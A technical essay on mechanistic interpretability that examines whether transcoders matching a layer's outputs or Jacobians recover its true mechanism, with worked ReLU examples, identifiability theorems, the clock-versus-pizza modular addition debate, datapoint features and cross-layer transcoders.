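Both neurons of the small layer from earlier are active at $(3, 1)$, and its Jacobian there is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

A single Jacobian doesn't show which neurons produced it, because we can split a matrix into outer products in many ways. Take a transcoder with features $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ and decoder vectors $(2, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$. At $(3, 1)$ it has the same Jacobian as the layer and the same output, $(7, 6)$. But at $(1, 2)$ it outputs $(4, -3)$, while the layer outputs $(5, 0)$.

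Jacobians at several inputs are more informative. Each neuron switches on or off at a flat boundary, where $w_i \cdot x + b_i = 0$. If we cross that boundary and no other, the Jacobian gains $u_i w_i^\top$ when the neuron switches on and loses it when the neuron switches off. On the way from $(3, 1)$ to $(1, 2)$, the second neuron switches off and the Jacobian loses

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix}$$

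Every row of this matrix is a multiple of the neuron's input weights, $(1, -1)$, and every column is a multiple of its output weights, $(1, 3)$. The position of the boundary gives the bias.

Olah bases his case for the Jacobian on this sum. Many sets of weights compute the same function, which makes it harder to read a mechanism from the weights directly. For example, we can reorder the neurons, or multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and divide its output weights by $c$. Neither change affects the sum, since $(u_i/c)(c\,w_i)^\top = u_i w_i^\top$. Olah therefore regards the Jacobian, taken as a function of the input, as in some sense a canonical form of the weights. The Jacobian also shows which neurons are active together, which depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

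*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses two more changes that leave the Jacobian the same. It adds neurons with zero output weights, and it duplicates neurons while halving the output weights of both copies. But deleting one copy of a duplicated neuron removes only half of the original neuron's contribution, so the Jacobian doesn't determine the effect of deleting a unit.

Knowing a network's Jacobian at every input gives almost the same information about its weights as knowing its output at every input, because two functions with the same Jacobian everywhere differ only by a constant. When we can check only a limited number of inputs, we learn more from the Jacobian than from the outputs.

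### Recovering a network from its gradients

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) worked out how large this advantage is in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. They were concerned that a company might give away its model by explaining the model's decisions with gradients. Their theorem covers a network with $d$ inputs, one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU neurons, a single output and no biases. The gradient of such a network is the sum of $u_i w_i$ over the active neurons, where each $u_i$ is a single number.

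Their algorithm picks a random line through the input space and uses binary search to find places where the gradient changes. When two points on the line are very close but have different gradients, probably only one neuron switches on or off between them, so the gradients differ by $u_i w_i$ or $-u_i w_i$ for that neuron. After $h$ searches, the algorithm has the weights of every neuron up to sign. It finds the signs by solving linear equations that use the network's outputs at $2h$ inputs.

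The number of gradient queries grows only as $h \log h$, where $h$ is the number of neurons, and doesn't depend on the number of inputs, $d$. An algorithm that uses only output values needs at least on the order of $dh$ queries, because the network has about $dh$ weights and each query returns one number. With 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons, and ignoring constants, the totals are about 500 gradient queries and 100,000 value queries. Milli and colleagues also trained copies of image classifiers to match the originals' gradients, which is a form of Jacobian matching. This took orders of magnitude fewer queries than training on outputs.

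The algorithm needs a separate step for the signs because the change at a boundary doesn't reveal on which side the neuron is active. For any number $z$, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \text{ReLU}(-z) + z$. Replacing a neuron by its mirror image therefore changes the function only by a linear term, which has no boundary. Milli and colleagues assume that the input weight vectors are linearly independent, which rules out any ambiguity. Without this assumption the linear terms can cancel, as they do here:

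$$\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) + \text{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2) = \text{ReLU}(-x_1) + \text{ReLU}(-x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

Both sides have three neurons and give the same output and gradient at every input where the gradient exists. But at $(1, 1)$, two neurons are active on the left and only one on the right, so reordering and rescaling the neurons can't turn one network into the other.

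Mirroring a set of neurons preserves a layer's function only if the outer products of their input and output weight vectors sum to zero. Linearly independent input weight vectors would rule this out, but MLP layers in language models usually have more neurons than inputs, so theirs can't be independent. Still, these layers have many outputs, which makes an exact cancellation very unlikely in a trained layer. The function of a ReLU MLP layer therefore generally determines its weights, up to the order and scale of its neurons.

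A ReLU transcoder without a skip connection therefore essentially has to copy the layer's neurons to match such a layer's Jacobian at every input, which gives up sparsity. A useful transcoder can match the Jacobian only approximately, and theorems about exact equality don't determine how similar the parts of two networks must be when their Jacobians are merely close.

With a smooth nonlinearity, the layer's Jacobian is still a sum of outer products, but each is multiplied by the slope $\sigma'(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$, so the terms grow and shrink gradually as $x$ changes, with no sharp boundaries.

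### Two networks for the absolute value

A skip connection makes the sign ambiguity unavoidable, because it can absorb any linear term. Compare these two networks:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad g(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - x$$

$f$ and $g$ both compute the absolute value of $x$, so their slopes are −1 below zero and 1 above it. At $x = 2$, the terms of $f$ are 2 and 0, and those of $g$ are 4 and −2. If we delete the $\text{ReLU}(x)$ unit from each, $f$ outputs 0 and $g$ outputs −2. We couldn't have predicted this difference by comparing the outputs or derivatives of the intact networks, since these are equal.

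The network $g$ has the same form as the skip transcoders of Paulo and colleagues. In any skip transcoder with ReLU features, we can replace a feature with its mirror image and adjust the skip connection and output bias to compensate. Sparsity usually favours one version, though. If a feature is active on 1% of tokens, its mirror image is active on nearly all the other tokens.

Matching the Jacobian guarantees the right total effect of an earlier feature through the layer, but not the right division of that effect among the layer's units, and an attribution graph needs both. For example, if an earlier feature raises $x$ from 2 to 2.1, both networks' outputs rise by 0.1. In $f$, the whole effect passes through $\text{ReLU}(x)$. In $g$, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ contributes 0.2 and the skip connection contributes −0.1.

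### Several layers

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) proves that, in all but exceptional cases, a neuron's boundary in a deep ReLU network bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. First-layer boundaries are therefore flat, and the bends in later boundaries reveal the weights between neurons and something about the order of the layers. If the boundaries of every two connected neurons cross somewhere, the network's boundaries generally determine its architecture and all the hidden layers' weights, up to the order and scaling of the neurons. Using only a network's outputs, the paper's algorithm recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

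Other theorems address whether the function alone identifies the weights. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, consider networks with one output, at least two neurons in every hidden layer, and no layer wider than the one before. For each such architecture, they construct a network whose function determines its weights, up to the order and scaling of its neurons, among almost all networks of that architecture. This does not show that a typical trained network is identifiable.

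*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) extends the result to every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two. Each of these architectures has an open set of identifiable networks, so such networks aren't isolated exceptions. Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of non-identifiable networks whose functions no smaller version of the same architecture could compute. These networks' weights can vary continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function. A deep network's function may therefore determine its weights or only constrain them, depending on the network.

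Two networks with different depths can also compute the same function, and *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives an example with two hidden layers in one network and one in the other. A simple case is

$$\text{ReLU}(1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

Both sides are 0 for negative $x$, equal to $x$ between 0 and 1, and 1 above that. The left side applies two neurons in sequence, while the right side applies two in parallel. Their slopes are the same everywhere except at the kinks, where both are undefined.

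By the chain rule, the end-to-end Jacobian of two layers is the product of their separate Jacobians, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. Consider two ways to multiply positive numbers:

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}, \qquad xy = \exp(\ln x + \ln y)$$

For $x = 3$ and $y = 4$, the first method computes the squares 49 and 1, subtracts them and divides by 4. The second adds two logarithms, about 1.10 and 1.39, and exponentiates the sum. Both give 12, with derivative 4 with respect to $x$ and 3 with respect to $y$. Their derivatives agree at all other positive inputs too, so an end-to-end comparison cannot distinguish the two methods.

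We could distinguish the algorithms by comparing their intermediate quantities. Training transcoders on every layer's output does some of this, but the early features of a cross-layer transcoder can still produce a later step's result without using the earlier step's result.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is a well-known case of a task with two proposed algorithms. It wraps around like the hours on a clock, so with modulus 12, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. The networks typically placed each number $a$ on a circle, at $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$. Zhong and colleagues concluded that some networks then used an algorithm they call the clock, and others used one they call the pizza.

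A clock network adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as $\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$. A pizza network averages the two points. Their midpoint lies on a line through the centre of the circle, and the direction of that line depends only on $a + b$. The networks' scores for a candidate answer $c$ are

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos \tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

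Both scores are highest at the correct answer. The pizza score is also multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is close to zero when the two points are nearly opposite each other. A pizza network therefore combines several circles with different values of $w$. Zhong and colleagues' pizza network was 32.8% accurate when they kept just one circle and 91.4% accurate with three.

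"The Clock and the Pizza" compares the gradients of an output score with respect to the vectors for $a$ and $b$, the two numbers a network is trained to add modulo a fixed number. A pizza network uses only the sum of the two vectors, so the gradients are identical. A clock network multiplies components of one vector by components of the other, so each gradient depends on the other number. For an ideal clock with one circle, the cosine similarity of the two gradients is $\cos w(a-b)$, which averages to zero over all pairs. In two trained networks, the average similarity was 99.37% for the pizza and 33.36% for the clock.

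The two networks' outputs also differed. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the correct answer's score depends on the difference $a - b$, on a scale from 0 to 1 that they call distance irrelevance. The pizza network had a value of 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. The networks choose the same answers but score them differently, so they don't compute the same function. In the absolute-value networks, both the outputs and the derivatives are equal.

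Symmetric gradients are stronger evidence that a network isn't using the clock algorithm than that it is using the pizza algorithm. Any network that begins by adding the two vectors has symmetric gradients, whatever it does with the sum. Zhong and colleagues therefore use gradient symmetry to rule out the clock and distance irrelevance to identify the pizza.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both algorithms are versions of a single algorithm, an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the approximate version, each first-layer neuron responds to a group of answers that are close together on its circle,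 and the correct answer lies where the groups overlap. For modulus $n$, the number of circles needed grows only as $\log n$.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that the clock doesn't arise naturally in trained networks. The paper examines the inputs to a group of neurons that share a circle in Zhong and colleagues' published clock network. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the same kind of disc as in a pizza network, whereas an ideal clock would have put them on the circle's edge.

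They also recalculated gradient symmetry for hundreds of networks and found that it doesn't always separate those with learned attention, which supposedly produce clocks, from those with fixed attention, which supposedly produce pizzas. But the two groups still differed considerably in gradient symmetry. Their distributions were 0.775 apart on a statistical measure of distance, compared with only 0.208 for distance irrelevance. Networks with similar internal geometry can evidently respond differently to small changes in their inputs.

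*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives another description of the computation, in which two-layer networks do this task by majority vote. Each neuron gives a noisy signal based on one circle, and the noise cancels because the neurons' phases are spread evenly. If this is right, the algorithm is a property of the whole group of neurons, and studying one neuron at a time could easily miss it.

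Tests for a clock can also mislead. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the terms of the clock formula explain 81% of the variance in scores generated by the pizza formula, and vice versa, so a good fit to either formula doesn't show which one a network uses. The paper's own networks have a distance irrelevance of 0.976 to 0.990, which suggests a clock. However, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also find high values in networks that receive the two vectors side by side and don't compute a clock, so this measure isn't conclusive either.

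This dispute is largely about how detailed the description of an algorithm should be. The networks share an algorithm if it is described as "place the numbers on circles and combine the evidence", but they may not if the description includes how they combine two points on a circle.

### What counts as the same mechanism?

Definitions of mechanistic faithfulness have the same difficulty, and the absolute-value networks $f$ and $g$ bring out the differences between them.

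In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues define faithfulness as how closely a replacement layer's response to changes in its input matches the original layer's. For very small changes, this means comparing Jacobians. They flatten the two matrices into vectors, compute the cosine similarity at each input and average the results. By this measure $f$ and $g$ are perfectly faithful to each other, with a similarity of 1 wherever the derivative exists. The measure is practical because researchers can calculate it for real language models without knowing the true algorithm. But cosine similarity ignores scale, so a replacement whose Jacobian was ten times the original's would also get a perfect score.

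A different definition requires that for every intervention on the replacement, such as deleting a feature, some change to the original's weights has the same effect. Suppose $f$ is the original and $g$ the replacement. Deleting the ReLU unit from $g$ leaves $-x$, which $f$ also computes if we reverse the sign of the output weight of $\text{ReLU}(x)$. Deleting the skip connection from $g$ leaves $2\,\text{ReLU}(x)$, which $f$ computes if its output weights are 2 and 0. So $g$ passes if we allow any change to the weights of $f$. It fails if we allow only deletions, because deleting units from $f$ can leave only $\text{ReLU}(x)$, $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ or zero.

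Even the more permissive version is hard to satisfy in other cases. Let the original be $y = wx$, with the single weight $w = 1$, and let the replacement be $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$. The two are equal everywhere, but deleting the replacement's second unit leaves $\text{ReLU}(x)$, which no value of $w$ gives. A transcoder can have the same problem if it splits one of the layer's operations into many features, because there may be no change to the layer's weights that matches deleting just one of them.

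We can also define faithfulness by the intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* takes this approach, focusing mainly on replacements that match the model's behaviour but turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations. The networks $f$ and $g$ use different steps, since $f$ adds the positive and negative parts of $x$, while $g$ doubles the positive part and subtracts $x$. But both have only one nonlinear layer, so they have the same structure if we count only the steps between layers. This definition therefore also depends on how finely we divide the computation.

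A more practical view is that differences in mechanism matter only when they lead to wrong predictions about the model's behaviour on new inputs. On this view, the difference between $f$ and $g$ is harmless because they agree on every number, and so is the difference between the two methods of multiplication. An incorrect Jacobian still matters if new inputs are likely to vary in the directions where it is wrong.

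Which definition to use depends on what researchers want to do with a transcoder. They can use $f$ and $g$ interchangeably to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. But to predict the effect of deleting a unit inside the model, they need to know whether the model contains $f$ or $g$, and they can't learn that from even a perfect Jacobian match.

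## How can a transcoder copy a layer's outputs by a different mechanism?

A transcoder can match a layer's outputs without matching its derivatives, so it can use the wrong mechanism. Olah's small example gives a reason why training might not prevent this: the sparsity penalty can be lower for the wrong mechanism than for the right one. His transcoder replaces a single layer whose workings we know exactly, so we can check which of the transcoder's features correspond to something in the layer.

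### A layer that computes absolute values

The original layer applies the two-neuron absolute-value network from earlier to each input coordinate:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The coordinates don't interact. Each coordinate of a training input has a fixed probability, called the density, of taking a random value between −1 and 1, and otherwise it is zero. When the density is low, few coordinates are nonzero at once.

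The transcoder's loss is the squared output error plus a sparsity penalty. For a feature with activation $z$, the penalty has the form

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bz)$$

Near zero, this penalty rises with slope $A$, like the usual L1 penalty on the sum of activations, but it then levels off at $A/B$. A strongly active feature therefore adds hardly more to the total than a moderately active one, and the total is roughly proportional to the number of active features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an earlier trial of this penalty on sparse autoencoders, meant to stop the L1 penalty from shrinking the activations. The autoencoders preserved more of the model's performance at a given L0. But their features were harder to interpret, some were active on more than 10% of inputs, and Anthropic set the penalty aside at the time.

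In the absolute-value problem, the L1 penalty produced duplicate features wherever the transcoder had spare capacity. This is expected because an L1 penalty is the same for one feature with activation 1 as for two copies with activation 0.5 each. The tanh penalty is larger for the two copies, and with it the transcoder learned almost exactly the layer's own neurons, one feature for $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$ and one for $\text{ReLU}(-x_i)$.

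### One repeated input

Olah then replaced a fraction of the training inputs with a single fixed vector:

$$p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$$

The layer treats $p$ like any other input: three of its neurons are active, and each handles one coordinate. But the transcoder learned a new feature that recognises $p$ as a whole and writes $p$ to the output:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

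This is a datapoint feature, a term from *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes a small network trained to compress vectors with 10,000 coordinates into two numbers and reconstruct them. With few training examples, the network gave each example its own direction in the two-dimensional space, but with many, it gave directions to five of the coordinates instead. In an extension by Adam Jermyn, one of 30,000 examples appeared five times, and the network gave it a direction in place of one of those five coordinates. The network under study had memorised that example, so a faithful description of the network would include a datapoint feature, whereas in the absolute-value problem only the transcoder memorises.

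An idealised version of the feature, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, makes the arithmetic easy. (Training finds its own values of $\lambda$ and $b$.) Consider only the first three coordinates, and suppose that no other feature is active at $p$. There $p \cdot x = 3$, so the activation is 1 and the output is $(1, 1, 1)$, which is exactly right. The Jacobians of the layer and the feature are

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{feature}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

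The two Jacobians differ by 1 in six entries, so the squared Frobenius distance between them is 6. Their cosine similarity is $3/(\sqrt{3} \cdot 3) \approx 0.58$. If the first input coordinate rises to 1.1, the layer outputs $(1.1, 1, 1)$, while the feature outputs $(1.1, 1.1, 1.1)$.

An attribution graph drawn at $p$ would contain the same mistake. Suppose three earlier features each supply one coordinate. The graph would show each feature contributing to all three outputs, whereas in the layer each affects only its own. Removing the second feature changes the layer's output to $(1, 0, 1)$, but the datapoint feature would switch off and output nothing.

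Other choices of $\lambda$ don't correct the Jacobian. The feature is exact at $p$ only if $3\lambda - b = 1$. Its Jacobian there is $\lambda$ times the all-ones matrix, which has the same cosine similarity of 0.58. With $\lambda = 1/3$, the feature responds correctly when the three coordinates rise together, but it is also active on every input where their sum is positive. A larger $\lambda$ makes the feature more selective and its slope steeper.

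None of this has much effect on the reconstruction error. The idealised feature is active only when the first three coordinates add up to more than 2. Apart from $p$ itself, this happens on a fraction $\text{density}^3/48$ of the inputs, or about one in 48,000 at a density of 10%. The error could stay small even if the repeated inputs weren't identical. If each of the three coordinates varied around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean squared error would be $6 \times 0.1^2 = 0.06$, or 2% of the squared length of the output. A transcoder could therefore have a datapoint feature for a tight cluster of inputs as well as for an exact repeat.

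### The saving in active features

At $p$, the faithful solution needs three active features, while the datapoint feature produces the same output alone. If each active feature adds $c$ to the sparsity penalty and a fraction $r$ of the inputs equal $p$, the datapoint feature lowers the average penalty by $2rc$, so there is no reduction without both repetition and a sparsity penalty. Olah trained transcoders over a range of repetition rates and penalty strengths, and found that their product controls whether datapoint features form.

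The argument also works with an L1 penalty instead of tanh if we require every decoder vector to have length 1. At $p$, the total penalty is then 3 for the three separate features and about 1.73 for the datapoint feature, which needs an activation of $\sqrt{3}$.

The saving has a price elsewhere. If the three ordinary features stayed active at $p$, the total output would be twice too large. In a run with 5% repetition, a rate low enough that memorisation was marginal, Olah found that the transcoder kept a feature for each of the three coordinates but had rotated their encoder vectors so that they no longer responded to $p$. For example, a feature for the first coordinate might compute

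$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6\,x_2 - 0.6\,x_3)$$

This feature is off at $p$ and gives the correct 0.8 at $(0.8, 0, 0)$, but at $(0.8, 0.5, 0)$ it gives 0.5 when the first output should be 0.8. The corresponding feature for the second coordinate is 0.48 at $(-0.8, 0, 0)$, where the second output should be zero. A sparse input distribution makes the first error rarer, but the second occurs even when only one coordinate is nonzero, so training has to balance such errors against the benefit at $p$. The weights here are illustrative, but any rotation of this kind makes a feature depend on coordinates that the layer keeps separate, so memorising one input can distort the transcoder's account of many others.

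To detect memorisation, Olah looks at what each feature $f$ writes to the output at $p$. Call this vector $y_f(p)$, and let $\hat{p}$ be the unit vector in the direction of $p$ and $e_j$ the unit vector along coordinate $j$. The feature's memorisation score is

$$m(f, p) = \text{ReLU}\!\left(y_f(p) \cdot \hat{p} - \max_{j \le 3}\, y_f(p) \cdot e_j\right)$$

The idealised datapoint feature writes $(1, 1, 1)$, so its score is $1.73 - 1 = 0.73$. An ordinary feature writes $(1, 0, 0)$ and scores zero, because $0.58 - 1$ is negative. A transcoder's total score is the sum of its features' scores. Olah calls the measure crude. One weakness is that it ignores what a feature reads, so a feature that responded to $x_1$ alone but wrote $(1, 1, 1)$ would also score 0.73.

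He then built a library of expected features, consisting of the layer's own neurons and the datapoint feature. He recorded each trained feature's contribution to the output over many inputs and expressed it as a sparse combination of the library entries' contributions. This is how he identified the datapoint feature in the 5% run. The method works because the layer is simple enough that one can list the candidates in advance. In the same example, penalizing the difference between the two Jacobians removes the datapoint feature.

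### Unfaithful and untidy descriptions

The datapoint feature would pass many of the usual checks on a transcoder, because it responds to one recognisable input, lowers the number of active features and adds no error at $p$. Two half-strength copies of $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ give the right output and the right Jacobian at every input, but duplicate features like these, which appeared under the L1 penalty, look worse than the datapoint feature because they make the description unnecessarily long.

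Olah divides criticisms of SAEs and transcoders into failures of mechanistic faithfulness, which lead researchers to believe false things about the model, and failures of simplicity, which make true things harder to see. An example of a failure of simplicity is a transcoder that uses many separate features to approximate a curve, when the model might represent a quantity as a position along that curve. He considers faithfulness the more urgent problem because researchers can still learn true things from a faithful but untidy transcoder. He also expects faithfulness to be a matter of degree, and thinks that many common complaints involve both problems.

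*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loss with separate terms for faithfulness and simplicity. The method splits a model's weights into components and trains a second network to predict which components matter on a given input. The faithfulness term requires the output to stay about the same when the other components are removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. The simplicity term pushes each component to be as simple as possible. Without it, the whole network could count as one component, which would be perfectly faithful but explain nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues regard good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

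The sparsity penalty in a transcoder's loss favours simple descriptions. In the absolute-value problem, the simplest description of what happens at $p$ is false, so the penalty conflicts with faithfulness.

### What could play the part of p in text?

Some vectors in a language model repeat exactly across texts. Many models put the same marker at the start of every text. Since each token can receive information only from earlier tokens, the vector at this marker is always the same. The vector at the next position depends only on the marker and the text's first token, so it repeats whenever another text begins with that token.

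If texts are 1,000 tokens long, the start marker makes up 0.1% of the inputs, far below the 5% in Olah's run. But a dedicated feature could save more active features each time the marker appears. If a transcoder would otherwise use 64 features on the marker, replacing them with one would lower the average number of active features per token by about 0.06, compared with 0.1 for the datapoint feature in Olah's run.

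Training may not find a solution that uses as few features as possible. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that an SAE used about 10 features on the start marker, fewer than on other tokens, although a single feature could ideally have reconstructed it. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) excluded the marker from the training data for its Llama 3.1 8B Instruct transcoders because it made training unstable.

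Short sequences at the beginning of a text are also common, and *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) finds that many are more than a million times as frequent as the baseline in a standard web corpus. In the three layers it examines, an SAE reconstructed single tokens better the more frequent they were, which the paper interprets as memorisation of the most common tokens. But we would expect any method that minimises average error to have lower error on frequent inputs, so this doesn't establish that the SAE gave those tokens their own features.

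*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) reports that, among the features in the first layer of GPT-2 small that respond to a single token, 5.7% respond to one of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, 66.5% to one of the next 9,000 and 27.8% to one of the rest. The paper concludes that tokens of medium frequency are the most likely to have their own features. But the groups differ greatly in size. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so the shares per thousand tokens are 5.7%, 7.4% and about 0.7%. Per token, the most frequent group has nearly as many dedicated features as the medium-frequency group, and both have far more than the rare group. This fits the idea that repetition encourages dedicated features, although the model may also have dedicated mechanisms for common tokens.

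Common phrases are probably a more important case, because they occur throughout a text and researchers are more likely to study them. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for 1,500 two-word phrases in transcoders and in the neurons of the original layers. For each phrase, they selected the feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked whether the text that activated each one most strongly contained the phrase. The text contained the phrase for 75.6% of the features and almost none of the neurons.

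A phrase feature without a matching neuron resembles the datapoint feature, but the layer may still recognise the phrase through several neurons acting together. The selected neurons scored 0.988 on average at distinguishing text with the phrase from text without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features. We know that the layer doesn't treat $p$ specially in the absolute-value problem, but we can't tell from a dedicated phrase feature whether the language model has memorised the phrase or only the transcoder has.

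### Copies of layers with known parts

We can avoid this difficulty by copying a layer whose correct decomposition we know. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active on a token. They then trained a transcoder on one of these layers. The transcoder also had 8,192 features, of which 8 could be active, so it could have copied the layer exactly.

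The transcoder's normalised error was about 1%, but its vectors were often different from the layer's. Korznikov and colleagues found the most similar feature for each neuron, and the average cosine similarity was 0.56 for input vectors and 0.71 for output vectors. The best match among 8,192 random vectors of this length would have a similarity of roughly 0.25, so the transcoder had learned a good deal of the layer's structure. These averages may overstate the match, because the input vector and output vector closest to a neuron's could belong to different features.

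Korznikov and colleagues argue that a transcoder avoids some unfaithful solutions open to an SAE because it has to reproduce the layer's whole input-output behaviour. An SAE trained on the same layer's outputs reached a similarity of only 0.46 for the output vectors. The comparison shows that transcoders come closer than SAEs, but the transcoder's similarity of 0.56 at 1% error is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that it avoids those solutions.

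Too much sparsity pressure doesn't fully explain the mismatch. When the transcoder could use only 4 features per token, the similarities fell to 0.49 and 0.66. When it could use 16, twice as many as the layer, they rose only to 0.59 and 0.72.

Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the sparsity constraint altogether. They took an MLP layer with 10,240 neurons from Gemma 3 4B as the "teacher" and trained "students" with the same kind of neuron to reproduce its outputs on web text. They counted a teacher neuron as matched if some student neuron had a cosine similarity above 0.7 to it in both its input and output vectors. If each student neuron can match only one teacher neuron, the width of the student also sets an upper limit:

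| Student neurons | Most it could match | Teacher neurons matched |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 100% | 72.6% |
| 5,120 | 50% | 28.2% |
| 2,560 | 25% | 6.3% |
| 1,280 | 12.5% | 0.9% |

The widest student, which had the same shape as the teacher, left 2.3% of the output variance unexplained, and the narrowest left 15.2%. Matching the outputs exactly would generally force the neurons to match too, but with a 2.3% error, more than a quarter of the neurons had no counterpart. As the students became narrower, the number of matches fell much faster than the maximum possible number. The narrowest student had enough neurons to copy an eighth of the teacher's, but it copied almost none and still reproduced most of the output.

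A neuron's mean squared activation best predicted whether it had a match. In the narrowest student, a randomly chosen matched neuron had a higher mean squared activation than a randomly chosen unmatched one 94% of the time. Copying a neuron that contributes little to the output reduces output error only slightly, so training puts little pressure on the student to copy it, even if the neuron matters for some particular behaviour.

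A student can reproduce a teacher neuron's effect without having a matching neuron. For example, teacher neuron 4300 responds to opening brackets around asides. The 2,560-neuron student has a neuron that responds to opening brackets before citations, but it pushes the output the wrong way along neuron 4300's output direction. The student gets the right overall effect from neurons that respond to other punctuation and digits, mainly one that responds to dashes. Of the 100 tokens that activate the dash neuron most, 87 are also among the tokens on which neuron 4300 is one of the teacher's 32 most active neurons. Someone who studied only the student would conclude that the layer's output in this direction comes mainly from a dash detector.

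Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test in which a dense student with 1,024 neurons copied their sparse layer. Each student neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 teacher neurons, and teacher neurons that often occurred together tended to share student neurons. The datapoint feature also merges things that occur together. The dense student merges them because it has too few neurons, while the transcoder does so because merging reduces the number of active features.

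### How far can one layer diverge?

Olah uses sorting algorithms to explain why matching every layer's output should limit how far a transcoder's mechanism can diverge from the original network's. Many sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list, but two that have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm.

The comparison works best for differences between layers. If every transcoder has low error, a replacement that runs them in sequence must form roughly the same vectors as the model, in the same order. The datapoint feature and the dash neuron both satisfy this condition, because each goes wrong within a single step, where the wrong parts of the input produce the right output. The steps are also fairly large. One MLP layer may contain thousands of neurons, and a sorting program with thousands of operations in every step would leave much more room for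 differences.

Olah designed the absolute-value problem to produce an unfaithful transcoder, but the student-teacher results suggest that a copy of a real layer can be unfaithful without a planted input or a sparsity penalty. However, all of these copies had to match one layer at a time. The argument from sorting is weaker for a cross-layer transcoder because its early features can write directly to the outputs of later layers.

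## Can a cross-layer transcoder skip steps that the model takes?

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has features that can write to the outputs of later layers, so it can produce the result of a long computation directly from the computation's inputs, even if the model takes several intermediate steps. The CLT can do this and still reconstruct every layer's output correctly.

### Why features write to several layers

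Suppose three consecutive MLP layers each add part of the same "Copenhagen" vector to the residual stream. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) need a Copenhagen feature in each layer, so an attribution graph shows three nodes for one concept. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent the concept with a single feature that writes to all three layers. When several layers compute a concept together like this, as if they were one large MLP layer, researchers call it cross-layer superposition.

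Cross-layer features make attribution graphs shorter. In Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs for an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output has 2.3 edges with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. The CLT and the PLTs have the same total number of features, 10 million. Shorter paths are easier to interpret, and there is less risk that one missing feature will break a chain and stop a researcher from tracing it further back.

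CLT graphs also leave less of the output unexplained. An attribution graph contains error nodes, which represent the part of each MLP output that the transcoder failed to reconstruct. These nodes affect later nodes, but the graph doesn't show what produced them. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node.

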